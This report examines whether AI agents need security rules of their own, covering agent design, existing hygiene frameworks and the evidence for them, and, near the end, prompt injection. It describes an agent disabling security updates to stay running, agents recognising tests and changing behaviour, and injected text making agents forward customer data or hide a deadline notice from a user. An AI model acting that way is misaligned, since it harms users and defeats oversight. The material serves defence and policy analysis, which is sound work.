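# Security Rules for AI Agents: Whether New Ones Are Needed and What They Would Cover

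## AI agents, cyber hygiene and the existing security frameworks

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and process invoices. To do this work, an agent reads material written by strangers, holds passwords or access keys, and acts without a person approving each step. Organisations already have many security rules for their computers and staff. It is an open question whether those rules, properly applied, are enough for agents or whether agents need new ones. The answer depends partly on an agent's components and partly on the assumptions behind the existing rules.

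### What an agent consists of

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* contains the nearest thing to an official international definition of agentic AI. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote this guidance in May 2026 with the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two American agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The six agencies describe agentic AI as one or more agents that rely on an AI model to interpret the state of the world, make decisions and take actions. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. According to the agencies, agents differ from earlier LLM systems because they work towards loosely specified objectives, act autonomously and make long-term plans. For example, an agent sends a reply itself instead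 of drafting it for a person to approve, as a chatbot does.

A company might put an agent in charge of its shared inbox and instruct it to answer what it can and pass the rest to the right person. The model inside the agent only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or send anything on its own.

The harness does that. It is the ordinary software around the model, which passes it information and runs its tool calls. When a message arrives, the harness sends the model the company's standing instructions, the new message and a description of the available tools. If a customer asks where an order is, the model outputs a request, in a fixed format, to look up the order number. The harness runs the lookup, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model produces a reply to send or a note handing the matter to a colleague. Because the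 model can act only through the harness, the harness can also enforce limits, such as refusing to send a message to more than ten recipients, whatever the model outputs.

Tools are the actions the agent can take, such as searching the mailbox, sending a message, reading the order database or issuing a refund. Each tool comes with permissions on another system. The company here is the operator, which runs the agent and decides what it may access. The developer, often a different firm, built the model or the agent. Outside data is everything the agent reads while working, including attachments and web pages, so anyone who knows an inbox agent's address can send text to the model.

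An agent's short-term memory holds the context for the current task, while its long-term memory persists between tasks. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), Lazer, Aryal and colleagues describe long-term memory as typically a vector database, which retrieves stored passages by similarity of meaning. The inbox agent might keep a note there that a certain supplier always writes from two addresses. If the note is wrong, replies weeks later will be wrong too. Larger systems also have sub-agents. In Lazer and colleagues' design, a coordinating agent routes subtasks to specialised agents that share short-term memory. One might sort the mail while another deals with invoices. According to the six agencies, some agents can create sub-agents by themselves.

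Lazer and colleagues rate how much freedom a system has on a scale from 0 to 4. A level 1 system drafts a reply on request. A level 2 system uses tools along preset paths, for example by fetching the order status for every message that contains an order number. A level 3 system plans, acts and reviews its own progress with little oversight. A level 4 system also learns continuously, which makes it very hard to audit. The inbox agent is at about level 3. From that level up, nobody can specify in advance the sequence of actions that a given email will set off, and most of the difficulty for security rules starts there.

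US federal documents now call AI agents "SI agents", where SI stands for "super intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), issued in October by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and CISA, defines them as systems that receive information and autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal. It lists much the same parts but calls the harness "scaffolding software". On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered executive agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", in The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST's topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by the next day.

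The change is one of wording. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order gives SI the meaning federal law already gives AI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), and the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond any human's, so a federal document about SI agents can seem to describe something far more exotic even when it may be about an inbox assistant. Giella found that federal agencies still mix the two terms, and California's governor has told state agencies to keep saying AI.

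### Cyber hygiene and cyber-safety

Cyber hygiene is the routine baseline of security measures that every organisation or user should keep up whatever the threat, much as people wash their hands without knowing which germs are present. For a long time the phrase was little more than a slogan. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), an American non-profit, set out to change that, and its *Establishing Essential Cyber Hygiene Version 8.1* describes the move from "a notion or tagline" to a list of specific actions.

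Cyber hygiene is meant to stop attackers who try the same trick on a million addresses and exploit any that are vulnerable. It requires no knowledge of a particular attacker, whereas a weapons manufacturer that expects to be targeted by a foreign intelligence service will study how that service breaks in, search its own network for traces of those methods and perhaps set up decoys. Attacks on AI agents can also be indiscriminate. Somebody who hides instructions for AI systems in a public web page need not know whose agent will read them, so even a fairly new kind of attack can call for a routine defence.

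A typical baseline, most of it in the overview guide that NIST (2024) issued for its Cybersecurity Framework, contains the following:

- an inventory of hardware, software and outside services, which can be as simple as a spreadsheet;
- prompt updates, automatic where possible, and replacement of software that its maker no longer supports;
- strong login, with a separate account for each person and, by now, a second proof of identity besides the password;
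- limited access, so that an account reaches only what its holder needs;
- regular backups, with one copy offline where ransomware cannot get at it, and a test that the copy really restores;
- logs from several sources, so that staff can spot unauthorised activity and reconstruct it afterwards;
- training in how to recognise common attacks and report anything suspicious.

Most of this applies easily to the inbox agent. The company can list the agent in its inventory, as NIST proposed in December 2025. *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* (2025), a summary by the law firm Covington, quotes a suggestion that inventories cover agents and keys along with "their integrations and permissions". Backups matter as much as before, perhaps more. Training is the exception, because the operator cannot put the agent through staff training, and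 changing how the underlying model behaves is mostly up to the developer.

Limited access is more precisely called least privilege, which means that a user or program gets only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The principle dates from the 1970s and has always applied to programs as well as people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners include it in their list of prerequisites for using agents. They specify limits on the exact resources, operations and timeframes, with temporary credentials that expire when the job is done. One of their examples of a violation is an email assistant with write access to any inbox. The company's agent needs access to the shared mailbox and the order database, but not to the payroll manager's mail, and it doesn't need permission to delete messages.

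Cyber-safety is wider than security because it means protecting people and organisations from harm through connected systems, including harm that involves no attacker. The six agencies give the example of an agent that is told to keep a system running as much as possible and switches off security updates because they require a restart. Federal bodies now treat such cases alongside attacks. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, groups attacks that target AI systems with harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish incidents by the system's role. In an ordinary cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target, whereas an agent can also be the source, for instance by making a payment that nobody authorised.

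### The frameworks that carry the baseline

The best-known framework is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, now in version 2.0. NIST (2024) describes it as a taxonomy of high-level outcomes that organisations of any size can use, and does not prescribe how to reach them. It groups the outcomes into six functions. Govern covers strategy, policy and responsibility, including oversight of suppliers. Identify means knowing what the organisation owns and what threatens it, and Protect includes most of the hygiene measures above. Detect means looking for signs of trouble, Respond means handling an incident once someone has found it, and Recover means returning to normal work. NIST divides the functions into categories, such as "Identity Management, Authentication, and Access Control", and the categories into numbered outcomes, which later documents can cite. For example, when NIST, NSA and CISA advise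 developers to limit an agent's access, they cite the framework's existing outcome on access permissions, PR.AA-05.

NIST is also adapting the framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, keeps all six functions and sets priorities within them for securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. The profile is not intended to replace existing frameworks.

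The CIS Controls are more concrete. They consist of 153 "safeguards", individual actions that a company can tick off, which CIS sorts into three implementation groups by an organisation's risk and resources. The first group, with 56 safeguards, is its definition of essential cyber hygiene. CIS describes this group in a handout as a minimum for all enterprises that helps those with little expertise fend off "general, non-targeted attacks". The second group adds 74 safeguards for more complex organisations. The third adds 23 for organisations that have security specialists and sensitive data and must defend against sophisticated attackers.

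Britain's Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme the government launched in 2014, is narrower still. It has five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. Backups and staff training are not among them. A company can get certified by answering a questionnaire, while the "Plus" version requires an assessor to test its systems.

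Zero trust is a design principle that spans these lists. Older corporate networks let anyone who had got inside move about freely. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, even from inside the network, to establish who or what is making it and whether it is allowed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this for agents, with a central point that decides on each request while the agent runs. They warn that if a system checks an agent's permissions only at start-up, an attacker who takes over a component later can exploit a stale "allow" decision.

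### Guidance, standards, contracts and law

All of these can loosely be called "rules", but they bind in very different ways, and much of the confusion about whether agents need new rules comes from treating them as the same.

The Cybersecurity Framework, the six agencies' document and the October 2026 practices are all voluntary guidance. Technical standards are more exact because standards bodies write them so that products and organisations can be tested against them. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute, for example, has a standard on baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems, developed from a British government code of practice. Standards are normally voluntary too, unless a customer or legislator requires them.

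Customers can make security measures a condition of their contracts. NIST's overview guide advises organisations to write security requirements into their agreements with suppliers, and the British government requires Cyber Essentials certificates for some of its contracts. A supplier can refuse such terms, though it would lose the business, but it has no such choice when the law requires the measures. The European Union has gone furthest in legislating, with binding security duties for many digital products and essential services.

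Measures can move between these forms. NIST wrote its framework as voluntary guidance, and it remains voluntary for private companies, but a 2017 presidential order required federal agencies to use it. A measure such as logging an agent's actions could appear in a guideline, a standard, a purchasing contract and a statute at once. Someone can therefore consistently believe that agents need new technical guidance but no new law, or that the known measures are adequate but a law is needed because too few companies apply them.

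### What the frameworks take for granted

The existing frameworks share the assumption that programs do what their code says and discretion lies with people. In NIST's overview guide, the measures for people are accounts, policies and training in how to spot an attack, while those for software are an inventory entry, updates, scans and eventual replacement. Programs already have accounts too, and the full framework covers credentials for services and hardware as well as for users. But a backup program uses its account the same way every night, so whoever sets its permissions knows fairly well what it will do with them. An agent's permissions only limit what it can do, and what it does within those limits depends on the text the model reads.

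One of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios shows how AI agents differ from conventional software. A company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply the latest patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because its permissions allow both. A conventional patch installer with the same excessive access would have been a risk too, but no one could have made it delete the logs just by asking. Zero trust might not help much either. If the system checks only whether this agent may delete these files, it will allow the deletion.

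Specialists have noticed that existing controls do not always fit AI agents. Lazer and colleagues write that most current controls assume AI systems that are short-lived, narrowly scoped or supervised by a person. The six agencies want AI security to stay inside established frameworks, but they too find that governance designed for human actors does not always transfer to agents. These are expert judgements and do not rest on a count of failures. A sceptic can fairly reply that the assumption behind existing controls was never quite true. For decades attackers have typed database commands into web forms, and badly written sites have carried them out as if they came from the programmer. Programmers learned to prevent this by keeping commands separate from typed-in data, which required no new theory of security. The inbox agent is harder to protect because the company gave it the job of reading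 strangers' requests and acting on them.

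## The argument that agents need rules of their own

The inbox agent shows where existing controls may fall short, but one awkward example does not establish that agents need rules of their own. The full argument has four premises:

1. Agents combine features that neither ordinary software nor human staff combine. They take instructions from what they read, vary from run to run, hold authority that someone has delegated to them, and act faster than people can watch.
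2. These features cause harm even where operators follow today's baseline rules.
3. Reinterpreting the existing rules would not close the gap.
4. The remedies are stable and testable enough to be made into rules.

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If agents cause harm only where operators neglect the baseline, the solution is better enforcement. If the remedies change every few months, more research is needed before anyone writes a rule. So a person can think agents are dangerous and still reject the conclusion that they need rules of their own.

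### Attackers' agents, attacked agents and agents that cause harm unprompted

"The threat from AI agents" can mean at least three things. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (Koch, 2026), a synthesis of government, industry and academic reports, distinguishes attackers using agents, attackers targeting agents, and legitimate agents causing harm with no attacker involved. A criminal's agent might probe the company's web server for flaws. A stranger might email the inbox agent hidden instructions to forward other customers' orders, an attack called prompt injection. Or the inbox agent might misread a complaint and refund the wrong person.

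*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued by the American agency CISA on 30 November, covers toolkits such as ARTEX, Cairn and PentAGI, in which AI agents automate stages of a break-in. By then, CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

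According to CISA, the toolkits let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try more routes into each, but do not change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. Most of CISA's advice is therefore familiar: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing updates promptly, using login methods that resist phishing, applying least privilege, segmenting networks, collecting logs centrally and rehearsing incident response. Only a few items address speed specifically. CISA advises defenders to watch for high-volume bursts of activity and to name in advance the people who may carry out preapproved containment measures.

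Speed may matter more than that list suggests. Zorz (2026) points out in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* that when an intrusion goes from first foothold to data theft within minutes, people alone can't respond in time. Zorz also reports an argument by Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, that agents change who gets an attacker's close attention. Skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else got automated scans. Agents can comb through even a small firm's forgotten subdomains and old code, so obscurity no longer protects it.

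Even so, most of this is a reason to apply the existing rules sooner and more widely. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) quotes two security executives who agree with CISA that attackers still break in by the old routes. One of them, Roy Katmor of Orchid Security, complained that defenders still govern access "at human speed". That is a reason to shorten deadlines and automate some decisions. But the victim of such an attack might not run any agents itself, so rules about agents would do little to protect it.

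The case for new rules is stronger for agents that an organisation runs itself. For agents that attackers target, Koch lists an inventory of agents, least privilege, careful handling of passwords and keys, monitoring, and oversight of connections to other systems. These are largely the ordinary baseline controls, extended to agents. For agents that cause harm unprompted, Koch lists human approval, tools with built-in limits, policies written as code, testing, audit trails and the ability to undo changes. Hardly any of these appear in a scheme such as Cyber Essentials, which was designed to keep attackers out.

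### What agents combine

Ordinary software is fast and often has wide authority, but it is predictable enough that testers can establish beforehand what it will do. Employees take instructions from what they read, and two of them may handle the same letter differently, but they work slowly enough for companies to supervise them. Testing and supervision both work less well for an agent. Its behaviour varies, so testers learn less about what it will do next, and it works too fast for a supervisor to follow each step.

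The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe two difficulties in their May 2026 guidance. An agent may respond to identical prompts with different actions, partly because the model has an element of chance and partly because the surrounding context differs. Its processes can also run faster than people can monitor them. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) go further. They consider agents structurally impossible to test as deterministic systems, which always respond to the same input in the same way, so better testing methods would not solve the problem. An agent can behave differently when other agents are connected to it, and in the worst case it recognises a test and changes its behaviour.

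One objection is that none of these features is new. Phishing works because people follow instructions in emails, and Jenkins and colleagues themselves note that people, too, behave differently when they know someone is watching. Automated trading programs have for decades placed orders faster than anyone can watch. But the trading example also supports the case for new rules, because American and European regulators eventually required automatic limits on such orders.

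A better objection is that the combination is partly the operator's choice. The company could fix the order of the inbox agent's steps, withhold the refund tool, or have the harness hold every payment for an hour. Each of these changes makes the agent more like ordinary software, and less useful. So the premise is true of agents as many companies want to use them, but not of everything sold as an agent. A rule that covered anything labeled an "AI agent" would therefore burden even a program that fetches order numbers along a preset path. Drafters could avoid this by defining the rule's scope by features, so that it applies only to systems that read strangers' text and can also move money.

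### Harm where the baseline is in place

Suppose the company has done everything right. The inbox agent has its own account, which can access only the shared mailbox, order database and refund tool it needs. Its software is up to date and its actions go into a log. A customer then writes a persuasive but false account of a lost parcel, and the agent refunds the money. Nobody broke in or stole a password, and the agent used only permissions it was supposed to have. An employee could have made the same mistake, but probably not four hundred times in one morning.

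Jenkins and colleagues give a privacy example with the same structure. A user asks an agent to book a restaurant table. The agent gives the user's address to one restaurant, the booking fails, and the agent tries another. The user consented to a booking, but the first restaurant now has an address it doesn't need. Consent rules that treat permission as a single event offer little guidance on retries like this.

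The official guidance supports this premise less than one might expect. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate each of five classes of risk with a scenario, and in three of them the company has given an agent far more access than its task needs. In one, a procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and the company checks its permissions only when installing it. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's authority to alter contracts and approve payments. Existing rules already forbid this arrangement, so the scenario is an argument for following them.

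The agencies' accountability scenario supports the argument better. Several agents, each with a limited scope, work together to approve payments, and an incorrect payment goes through. The decision is spread over planning, retrieval and execution agents, so it is hard to tell which component or design choice caused the error. No agent has excessive access, although a sceptic could point out that the logs are fragmented and that better logging is also an old recommendation.

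All of these cases are invented, and the history of real breaches gives reason to doubt claims that basic security measures cannot handle a threat. According to the NCSC, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, Cyber Essentials began with a predecessor agency's investigation of attacks on several large organisations. The agency judged that capable actors were behind all of the attacks, but the techniques were not cutting-edge, and one or more of five technical controls would have stopped each attack from progressing.

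But that history concerns attackers who had to break in. The customer with the false story only had to write to an address the company publishes, so the five controls against break-ins would not stop this, however well the company applied them. The premise therefore seems right in principle. Invented cases cannot show how often such harm occurs or whether it is large enough to justify a rule. Answering those questions requires real incidents of each kind.

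### Rethinking the concepts or keeping the frameworks

Even if the baseline misses some harms, the remedy might be to interpret the existing rules more broadly. Two documents from 2026 appear to give opposite answers to whether new rules are needed.

The six agencies' guidance is the most authoritative case for staying within the existing frameworks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue that AI systems are "fundamentally IT systems". They run on software and hardware, communicate over networks and face many of the same threats as other computers. Organisations should therefore handle their security within established frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. The agencies divide the risks into five classes:

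- privilege risks, where an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its keys or impersonates it;
- design and configuration risks, such as unvetted outside components or permissions that the system checks only at start-up;
- behaviour risks, where an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody foresaw, deceives people, or follows an attacker's manipulation;
- structural risks, which come from connecting agents, tools and data so closely that one error spreads through the system;
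- accountability risks, where nobody can reconstruct why an agent did what it did.

The agencies then recommend practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. They want operators to start small and expand an agent's autonomy only as experience justifies it. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a simpler solution would do, including eliminating the task. This caution contrasts with the document's opening observation that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence and support mission-critical work.

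The agencies also concede a good deal to the other side. They admit that governance designed for people does not always suit agents, that the relevant standards are immature, and that existing catalogues of threats may miss attacks unique to agents. Until practices and standards mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly. If the established frameworks were already sufficient, it would be hard to explain why a company may use them to protect its payroll but should keep agents away from that payroll. The agencies could fairly answer that caution is normal with any immature technology, but that would mean the work on securing agents is unfinished and should take place within those frameworks.

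Jenkins and colleagues published the opposing view in July 2026. Their paper came out of a three-day workshop in Valencia in March, where thirty experts from universities, industry and government discussed future uses of agents, the obstacles to securing them and possible research. Jenkins and colleagues conclude that basic concepts such as consent, traceability and certification were made for "bounded, deterministic, attributable systems". They argue that agents don't fit this description, so the concepts require "reconceptualisation rather than refinement".

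Jenkins and colleagues' most convincing example is certification. An assessor examines a system and issues a certificate on the assumption that the system will keep behaving the same way. An agent may behave differently after an update or a change of tools, so they consider one-time certification insufficient and call for continuous auditing. They add that the techniques for doing this at scale are at an early stage.

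The body of the paper is more cautious than its conclusion. On legal responsibility, it says the challenge is to make existing, fragmented duties work across the many firms that contribute to an agent, not simply to create accountability from scratch. European law, for instance, already assigns obligations to providers, deployers, importers and distributors. The paper also describes the experts as divided over whether to revise, supplement or replace contextual integrity, the theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where someone first shared it. It leaves open whether the existing vocabulary of security is sufficient. A workshop on the challenges of agents is likely to identify many problems, but it does not test whether a modest amendment would solve them.

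The two documents also address somewhat different questions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are concerned with where the rules for agents should be kept, and Jenkins and colleagues with the concepts behind them. An organisation could keep everything in its existing security framework and still add measures that have no obvious precedent there, as the agencies do. For example, agents choose persuasively described tools more often, so the agencies recommend that tool descriptions avoid persuasive language, a rule no one has ever needed for a backup program.

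Neither document settles whether agents in general need rules of their own. Least privilege seems to need only conscientious application, with an agent treated as one more account. Periodic certification probably needs an added rule for when the agent changes between assessments. Persuasive tool descriptions look like a new subject. It is more useful to debate individual rules, and slogans such as "fundamentally IT systems" do not help much with that.

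### Whether hygiene rules reduce harm

A rule for agents is worth having only if it reduces harm, and it is unclear whether even ordinary security hygiene rules do. Cyber Essentials, the British certification scheme, is the best-studied example of such rules.

*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such, Ciholas and colleagues, 2019) used a random sample of 200 vulnerabilities from the 10,488 that a public database had recorded over two years. It also examined the networks of four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific service, a web developer and a hotel. Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The five controls would have fully mitigated 95 of those (69.3%), partly mitigated 40 (29.2%) and left 2 (1.5%) unmitigated. Most of the partial cases depended on a software maker releasing an update.

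Others tend to overstate these results when they repeat them. In its *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation*, DSIT (2024), Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, says the controls mitigate 99% of internet-originating vulnerabilities, but that figure includes vulnerabilities that the controls only partly mitigate. Such and colleagues also assumed that firms apply the controls almost perfectly, and they left out insiders, targeted attacks and users who fall for phishing. The phishing exclusion matters here because an employee fooled by an email is the nearest human counterpart to an agent that follows a stranger's instructions.

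Woods and Seymour, in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), object that attackers do not choose vulnerabilities at random, and only about 5% are ever exploited. (They also call the four firms hypothetical, although Such and colleagues describe interviews and configuration reviews at them.) A sample of vulnerabilities is therefore weak evidence of how many actual attacks the controls would stop. Insurance data ought to be more informative. DSIT cites an NCSC figure, based on 2022 claims, that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy.

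That is a large difference, but firms choose whether to get certified, and careful firms may be more likely to do so. DSIT's own survey of 606 current or former certificate holders supports this, since they thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the controls anyway. In a comparison survey, 516 organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident in their own security, which the evaluators attributed to likely overconfidence. Woods and Böhme, in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk*, warn more generally that simple statistical relationships between security and harm can be spurious. Certification probably does reduce claims, but the size of the reduction is unknown.

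Woods and Seymour reviewed 18 studies of real organisations, eleven from industry and seven from academia, to find out which measures matter most. The strongest predictor of trouble was the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach. In data from the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that used hardening techniques, such as switching off unneeded functions, were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. The second strongest predictor was how quickly organisations installed updates. In a study by the insurer Coalition, organisations with software its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times more likely to make a claim.

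In a Microsoft study, multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, cut the risk of an attacker taking over an individual account by 99%. But when Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer claims. Woods and Seymour suggest that some of the benefit disappears when an organisation rolls the measure out inconsistently, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. They conclude that how well an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control, so mandating specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. They would rather governments help organisations run their controls well, for example by funding public databases of vulnerabilities.

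This is probably the most serious general objection to new rules for agents. A requirement that a person approve an agent's payments is easy to write and easy to satisfy on paper. Mandates can still be useful, since the 80% figure comes from a scheme that specifies which controls organisations should have. But a rule for agents would need to specify what counts as a working control.

### What could go into a rule for agents

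Assessors would also have to be able to check compliance with any new rule. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say reliable validation is "nearly impossible" because current evaluation methods for agents can give different results after small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Greater unpredictability strengthens the case that agents differ from ordinary software, but it also makes it harder to argue that anyone can test the remedies.

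The tension mostly goes away if the rules apply to the harness and the permissions instead of the model. An assessor can establish that the harness blocks any refund above £50 until a person approves it, whatever text the model produces, but cannot establish that the inbox agent will never treat a false story as true. Jenkins and colleagues call this general approach a hybrid architecture, in which hard-coded rules lock certain actions and leave the agent's other decisions flexible. The approach is incomplete because the agent can still make many small refunds, and someone has to decide which actions to lock.

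Another problem is that a rule can fix a method just before a better one comes along. Woods and Seymour report, for example, that login codes from a dedicated app protected accounts better than codes sent by text message, so a law that had named text messages would have locked in the weaker method. Banking rules tend to prescribe organisational processes instead of particular technologies, and Woods and Seymour quote one justification for this, that such rules depend less on rapidly changing technology. The danger is greater for agents because, as Jenkins and colleagues judge, proposals such as monitoring software that works like an antivirus program for agents, or firewalls that filter what agents send and receive, are not yet mature enough for confident use.

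The NCSC points out that the basic control set of Cyber Essentials has remained the same since the scheme began, even though smartphones and cloud services have changed office computing. The controls lasted because they are general. "Install security updates", for example, applies to phones as well as desktop computers. A rule limiting what agents may do without approval could last just as long, but a rule requiring a particular brand of filter for hidden instructions would not. Some remedies are therefore ready to become rules, while the rest belong in voluntary guidance, which can be revised within months, rather than in a statute. Waiting for every remedy to mature also has a drawback, because companies are already deploying agents.

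### The question for each kind of harm

The argument is too general to accept or reject as a whole. The answer may differ for untrusted text, excessive permissions, bad components, false information, missing records and agents that misbehave unprompted. One way to judge each is to ask whether full compliance with existing rules would have prevented the harm.

*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) examined how well existing security controls work against ordinary breaches, using 45 real incidents reconstructed from a security provider's confidential reports. For each incident, the researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces the damage back through the events that made it possible, and marked where a control would have interrupted the chain. In an attack with the Black Basta ransomware, for example, secure configuration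 would have blocked the malicious commands that gave the attackers a foothold, and access control would have stopped the malware from creating its own accounts.

Badva and colleagues found that the five Cyber Essentials controls could stop most attacks in the initial phase. Once attackers had got further, organisations also needed backups, logging, monitoring and security awareness. Cyber Essentials includes none of these, but they are standard elsewhere, including in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. So a harm that gets past Cyber Essentials is a reason to write rules for agents only if a fuller baseline would miss it too.

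Least privilege creates a subtler difficulty, because after any incident somebody can call the permission that the agent misused excessive. By that standard, full compliance would have prevented nearly every incident. Asking whether compliance would have prevented an incident is informative only if "excessive" means that the operator could have known beforehand that the task did not require the permission. By this definition, the inbox agent's refund tool was not excessive, because the company wanted the agent to issue refunds, but write access to the payroll manager's mail was.

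Once those two points are settled, a "yes" means that the operator, or whoever supervises the operator, should apply the existing rules. If the answer is "no", the next question is whether adding a sentence to an existing rule would be enough, such as one that makes a certificate lapse when an agent gets new tools, or whether no existing rule comes close to covering the problem. In the case of the customer with the false story, the baseline security rules would not have helped, but a spending limit like those companies have long imposed on junior staff might have.

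## Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

The customer who invented a lost parcel lied to the inbox agent, but an attacker can also try to give it instructions. Suppose an attacker sends a question about delivery times and adds, in white text on a white background, an instruction to forward other customers' orders to an outside address. An employee wouldn't see the instruction, but the harness passes it to the model with the rest of the message, and the model may act on it.

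Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads that makes the system follow an outsider's instructions. Researchers call it indirect when the attacker leaves the text in something the agent may read, such as an email, a web page or a comment in a code file. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the system's chat window, as when a shopper tries to get a store's chatbot to ignore its rules.

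Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that many people now use "prompt injection", a term he coined, for any trick that makes a chatbot produce something embarrassing. He calls that jailbreaking and considers it a separate problem. A jailbreak mostly embarrasses the developer, but an injection can make an agent act against the company using it, so operators who confuse the two may conclude that injection doesn't concern them.

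### One stream of text

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts what comes next. The company's standing instructions and the customer's message therefore reach the inbox agent's model as one text. The harness can label where each part begins, but the labels are also text. Training can make the model give the company's part more weight, but nothing inside the model enforces that priority.

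Training the model to ignore every instruction in an email would not help. A customer who writes "please use my new address" is giving an instruction that the company wants the agent to follow. The agent has to use text that a stranger wrote to work out which of that stranger's requests are legitimate.

### Why SQL injection is a misleading comparison

Many security specialists assume this problem is like SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types commands in SQL, a database language, into a web form. Parameterised queries prevent that attack. The site sends the database a fixed command with a gap in it and sends what the visitor typed, such as a surname, separately. The database treats anything in the gap as a surname, even if it contains a command, so the protection also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

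A language model does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. For this reason, David C, a technical director at Britain's NCSC, calls the comparison with SQL injection dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025. In one example, a recruiter asks a model to score CVs, one of which contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate. Developers can train the model to resist such instructions or mark the CV as data, but these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the way parameterised queries can eliminate SQL injection.

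A team that thinks of prompt injection as another form of SQL injection will look for the fix, install it and consider the matter closed. David C would rather teams treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The term comes from the confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. That means assuming that some injections will succeed, limiting what they can achieve, and keeping language models out of any system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

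David C also draws a warning from the history of SQL injection. Hackers first described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after websites had come to depend on databases and few had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and this time there may be no equivalent of the parameterised query for them to adopt later.

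### How often attacks succeed

The best evidence comes from public competitions in which people try to break agents for prize money. Gray Swan AI, which tests AI systems this way, held a large one in March and April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several leading developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents running on 22 models. The agents worked in 44 simulated deployments with mock tools and explicit policies.

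More than 62,000 attempts made an agent violate a policy, and every model failed on every target behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. For forbidden actions, as opposed to leaked data or harmful text, the gap was wider, at 36.8% and 4.2%. Participants chose their own methods, so this was not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that what an agent reads is a bigger weakness than what its user types.

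The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke policy in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With ten, most models broke policy in nearly all of them. Because these attacks had already worked at least once, the result shows how much an attacker can gain by reusing other people's attacks.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a later Gray Swan competition that used only indirect injections. An attack generally counted only if it made the agent do something harmful and, under a new condition, left no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. Hidden text in a marketing message makes the agent mark a notice about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The summary looks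 normal, so the user misses the deadline.

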